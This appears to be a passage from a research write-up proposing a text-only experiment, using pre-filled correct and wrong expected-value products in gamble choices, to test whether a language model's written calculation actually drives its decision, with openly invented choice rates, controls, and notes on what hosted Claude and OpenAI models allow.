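Swapping activations requires access to a model's internals. An experimenter with only text access can still test whether a written calculation drives a choice by making the calculation favour one option and the question another. This experiment is a proposal, and its choice rates are invented to show how the analysis works.

### Crossing the question with the calculation

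Gamble A offers a 34% chance of 48 tokens, so its expected value is 16.32 tokens. Gamble B offers a 64% chance of a prize that depends on the version of the question. With a prize of 23 tokens, B's expected value is 14.72, which is 1.60 less than A's. With a prize of 28 tokens, it is 17.92, which is 1.60 more than A's.

The experimenter also writes the start of the model's reply, a technique known as pre-filling. This text contains the two products and stops there:

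0.34 × 48 = 16.32

0.64 × 23 = 14.72

The model continues from that point and has to compare the two numbers itself. In half of the runs, the experimenter gives B's product as 17.92 when it should be 14.72, or as 14.72 when it should be 17.92, so the gamble with the lower expected value appears to have the higher one. Both wrong products have the correct last digit, in case the model checks last digits, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. The table gives invented rates at which a model chooses gamble A.

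| | Text values B at 14.72 and favours A | Text values B at 17.92 and favours B |
|---|---|---|
| B pays 23, so the question favours A | 95% (text correct) | 30% (text wrong) |
| B pays 28, so the question favours B | 70% (text wrong) | 5% (text correct) |

The effect through the text is the difference between the two columns, averaged over both questions:

((95 − 30) + (70 − 5)) / 2 = 65 points

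The direct effect is the difference between the two rows, averaged over both texts:

((95 − 70) + (30 − 5)) / 2 = 25 points

A model with these rates relies mainly on the written products. But the question still affects its choice after the products are written, perhaps because the model multiplies again or because it already leaned towards one gamble.

The two effects always add up to the difference between the cells in which the question and the text agree, here 95 − 5 = 90 points. If that difference is small, the test can reveal little. A cautious model, for example, might nearly always take B, whatever the expected values, because B is more likely to pay something. The experimenter should therefore include pairs in which A is the safer gamble. She could also tell the model to maximise its average winnings, but the test would then show whether the model uses the calculation when told to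 follow expected value. It might not do so without that instruction.

She should report all four rates as well as the two averages. Suppose a model chose A 95% of the time in every cell except the one where both the question and the text favoured B, where it chose A 5% of the time. This model leans towards A and rarely chooses B unless both favour it, but both effects would be 45 points, which could be mistaken for equal reliance on the question and the text.

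Averaging over many gambles can also mislead. If a model follows the text 70% of the time when the text conflicts with the question, it might do so at that rate on each gamble, or it might always follow the text on 70% of the gambles and never on the rest. In the second case, the experimenter would want to know how the two groups of gambles differ. The obvious thing to check is the difficulty of the arithmetic.

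### What four hypotheses predict

The four middle columns of the table show which gamble each hypothesis predicts when the products are easy and the text stops before the comparison. The last line is a verdict that agrees with the supplied products, such as "so gamble A is better". Products count as hard if the model cannot work out which gamble is better without writing.

| Hypothesis | Both favour A | Only the question favours A | Only the text favours A | Neither favours A | Last line restored | Hard products |
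|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation drives the choice | A | B | A | B | Still follows the text | Still follows the text |
| The calculation only accompanies the choice | A | A | B | B | Still follows the question | Follows neither |
| The model copies the last line | A | A | B | B | Now follows the text | Follows neither |
| The choice is overdetermined | A | Split | Split | B | Split | Now follows the text |

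The main experiment leaves out the last line so that a model cannot just copy it. A model that relies on copying must then use the question instead. The experimenter can separate copying from comparison more clearly by adding back a last line that contradicts the products. If the text gives 16.32 for A and 14.72 for B and then concludes that B is better, a model that compares the products should still choose A.

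A last line might also affect the choice just by making the calculation look finished. Liu tested this on the school-level word problems by cutting off a correct solution before the answer and adding a closing sentence with no number. The sentence made little difference to two of the models, but raised Gemma's accuracy from 5.8% to 21.3%. An experimenter who restores the verdict should therefore compare it with a closing line that gives no verdict, such as "That completes the calculation."

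Hard products are most useful for recognising an overdetermined choice. When the products are easy, the model can find the better gamble from either the question or the written calculation, and its choices split when the two conflict. When the products are hard, only the written calculation gives the model the expected values, so its choices should follow that calculation. If the calculation only accompanies the choice, the model ignores it and cannot work out hard products from the question, so its choices should depend on something else, such as a preference for the safer gamble.

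Multiplications that are hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. Testing a strong model might require a choice between a 34.7% chance of 4,816 tokens (worth about 1,671.2) and a 63.8% chance of 2,617 tokens (1,669.6) in one version of the question or 2,622 (1,672.8) in the other. Rough estimates cannot separate values this close. But even slight risk aversion would outweigh a margin of about 0.1%, so the experimenter would probably have to tell the model to maximise its average winnings.

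The invented rates fall between those predicted if the calculation drives the choice and those predicted if the choice is overdetermined. If making the multiplication harder reduced the direct effect from 25 points to nearly zero, the effect probably came from the model recalculating the answer from the question. If the effect stayed at 25 points, the question must influence the choice in some way that does not depend on multiplying, such as through the size of the prizes.

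### Using the model's own mistakes

Another version of the test uses the model's own errors, because a model might treat a wrong product that somebody else wrote differently from one it wrote itself. The model writes the whole calculation, and the experimenter collects the replies in which an arithmetic slip gives the worse gamble the higher expected value. She then counts how often the model chooses that gamble.

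When a calculation wrongly favors one of two gambles, the model should nearly always choose that gamble if the calculation drives its choice. If the calculation only accompanies a choice that the model can make correctly from the question, the model should usually choose the other gamble.

The low miscalculation rates among contrary choices suggest that strong models seldom make such slips on simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with equal chances of two outcomes, where finding the expected value takes little more than adding two amounts and halving the sum. Suppose a model slips in 2% of its replies to easy gambles, and one slip in four reverses the order of the expected values. The experimenter would need 10,000 replies to collect 50 useful ones. If harder gambles produced slips in 20% of replies, and half of those reversed the order, 500 replies would be enough.

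If a gamble is too hard for the model to calculate without writing, the model may have no correct leaning for its text to override. Its agreement with the wrong total would then show that the text influenced the choice, but not that the text could override a sound judgement. Testing whether it can requires gambles that the model usually gets right without writing but sometimes gets wrong in writing. Dalton found ten such cases among 100 sums, and gambles with several easy products to add up might produce more.

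The model's existing preference for one gamble could also cause the slip. To check for this, the experimenter can find out which gamble the model prefers when it answers without writing out its reasoning, then separately examine replies whose slips favour the other gamble. If the model follows those slips too, its existing preference cannot explain the choice. Comparing these replies with slip-free replies to the same gamble would show how much the choice changed.

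In the crossed experiment, the experimenter can also insert multiplication errors that the model made itself into new replies, which makes the text less artificial. She still needs errors in both directions and may have to write some of them herself.

### Controls

A model may choose a gamble because it came second in the question or because its product came last in the calculation. When Liu ended a solution with a subtotal from an earlier step instead of the answer, Qwen copied the subtotal 86% of the time and Llama 25% of the time. If gamble B's product always comes last, a similar habit would look like a preference for B. The experimenter should vary the order in the question and the order in the calculation separately, to tell which one matters.

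The test also needs repeated samples. With the invented rates, 50 replies in each cell would give both effects a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 200 in each cell would reduce it to about 5. But these replies would all concern a single gamble. Using 40 gambles with 50 replies in each cell would take 8,000 replies and give a much better idea of whether the result generalizes.

In an answer-only condition, the model names a gamble without writing anything first. This shows which products are hard for it. It also gives a baseline for what Yu and colleagues call the probability of sufficiency, the probability that supplying the reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose the model chooses the better gamble 55% of the time without a calculation and 95% of the time with a correct one. If a correct calculation never turns a right choice into a wrong one, the probability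 of sufficiency is

(0.95 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.89

so the calculation would correct about 89% of the wrong choices.

Some replies will point out that the supplied product is wrong, and leaving them out would change the result. Suppose that, in each cell where the text is wrong, 20 replies in 100 mention the error and all 20 choose the gamble the question favours. Excluding them would raise the effect through the text from 65 to 82.5 points and cut the direct effect from 25 to 7.5. The experimenter should therefore calculate the effects from all the replies first and then report those that mention the error separately. In this example, most of the direct effect comes from visible corrections, which are much less worrying than an influence that never appears in the text. The remaining 7.5 points could still include some silent checking, because a model may correct an error without mentioning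 it.

Refusals also need their own category. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often in their tests. If a model refuses mainly when the question and the text conflict, dropping the refusals would leave an unrepresentative set of choices in the conflict cells, which matter most.

### Models that hide their reasoning

An experimenter can run every part of the test on an open-weight model because she can download it, read all its reasoning, stop it at any point and change the text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models provide their raw chain of thought, but according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the models OpenAI hosts do not.

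Hosted models differ in what they allow. The table shows what Anthropic's models allowed in November 2026, according to the company's documentation. "Thinking" is Anthropic's name for the reasoning a model does before it replies.

| Part of the test | Open-weight model | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | Claude Opus 5, thinking off | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation supplied in the model's own reply | Yes | Yes | No | No |
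| Calculation supplied in the user's message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer without any reasoning first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when the model skips thinking |
| Full text of the model's own calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject a pre-filled reply. Earlier models accept one only with thinking off. The crossed experiment in its original form therefore works with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not with the newest Claude models.

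Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* recommends that developers who used pre-filling to continue an interrupted reply instead quote the earlier text in the user's message and ask the model to continue. An experimenter could supply the two products the same way. But a model might check a calculation quoted by a user more carefully than its own, or defer to it more readily. Running the pre-filled and quoted versions on a model that accepts both would show how much the difference matters for that model.

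The natural version works without pre-filling, but it requires all the text the model writes before it chooses. Turning thinking off provides this, because any calculation then appears in the visible reply. The option is becoming less common. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, allows it only at "high" effort or below, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 had no such limit. Claude Opus 5.5 does not allow it at all. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists "none" as an effort setting for GPT-5.5.

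When thinking is on, a calculation in the visible reply may only repeat a result that the model reached in its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries of that reasoning do not solve this problem. Anthropic has a different model write its summaries, which may introduce calculation errors or leave out ones that were in the reasoning. Most models and providers do return their reasoning text, according to *Reasoning Tokens*, a page from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. An experimenter would still have to check that the text is complete and not a summary.

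She also cannot edit Claude's hidden calculation, because Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. She generally cannot keep that reasoning and change the question either, because the newest models check for changes to earlier messages and may reject the request if they find any. According to Anthropic, accounts opened before 31 August 2026 are exempt from this check for some models, including Claude Opus 5.5. With such an account, she might be able to measure the direct effect, but she would have to rely on a summary to judge which gamble the reasoning favoured.

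Even when thinking is always on, Claude can skip it on a simple request, and the response then contains no thinking block. An experimenter can use these responses to see what the model chooses without reasoning. They will mostly involve easy gambles, however, so they provide little evidence about hard ones.

The number of hidden reasoning tokens (text tokens the model generates while reasoning), which OpenAI reports for each response, can also provide a clue. The experimenter could supply the two products in the user's message and compare the token counts for correct and wrong products. If wrong products led to much longer reasoning, the model probably detected the conflict, even if the conflict does not appear in its reply. Equal counts would be harder to interpret, because a model that always redoes the multiplication would use about as many tokens either way.
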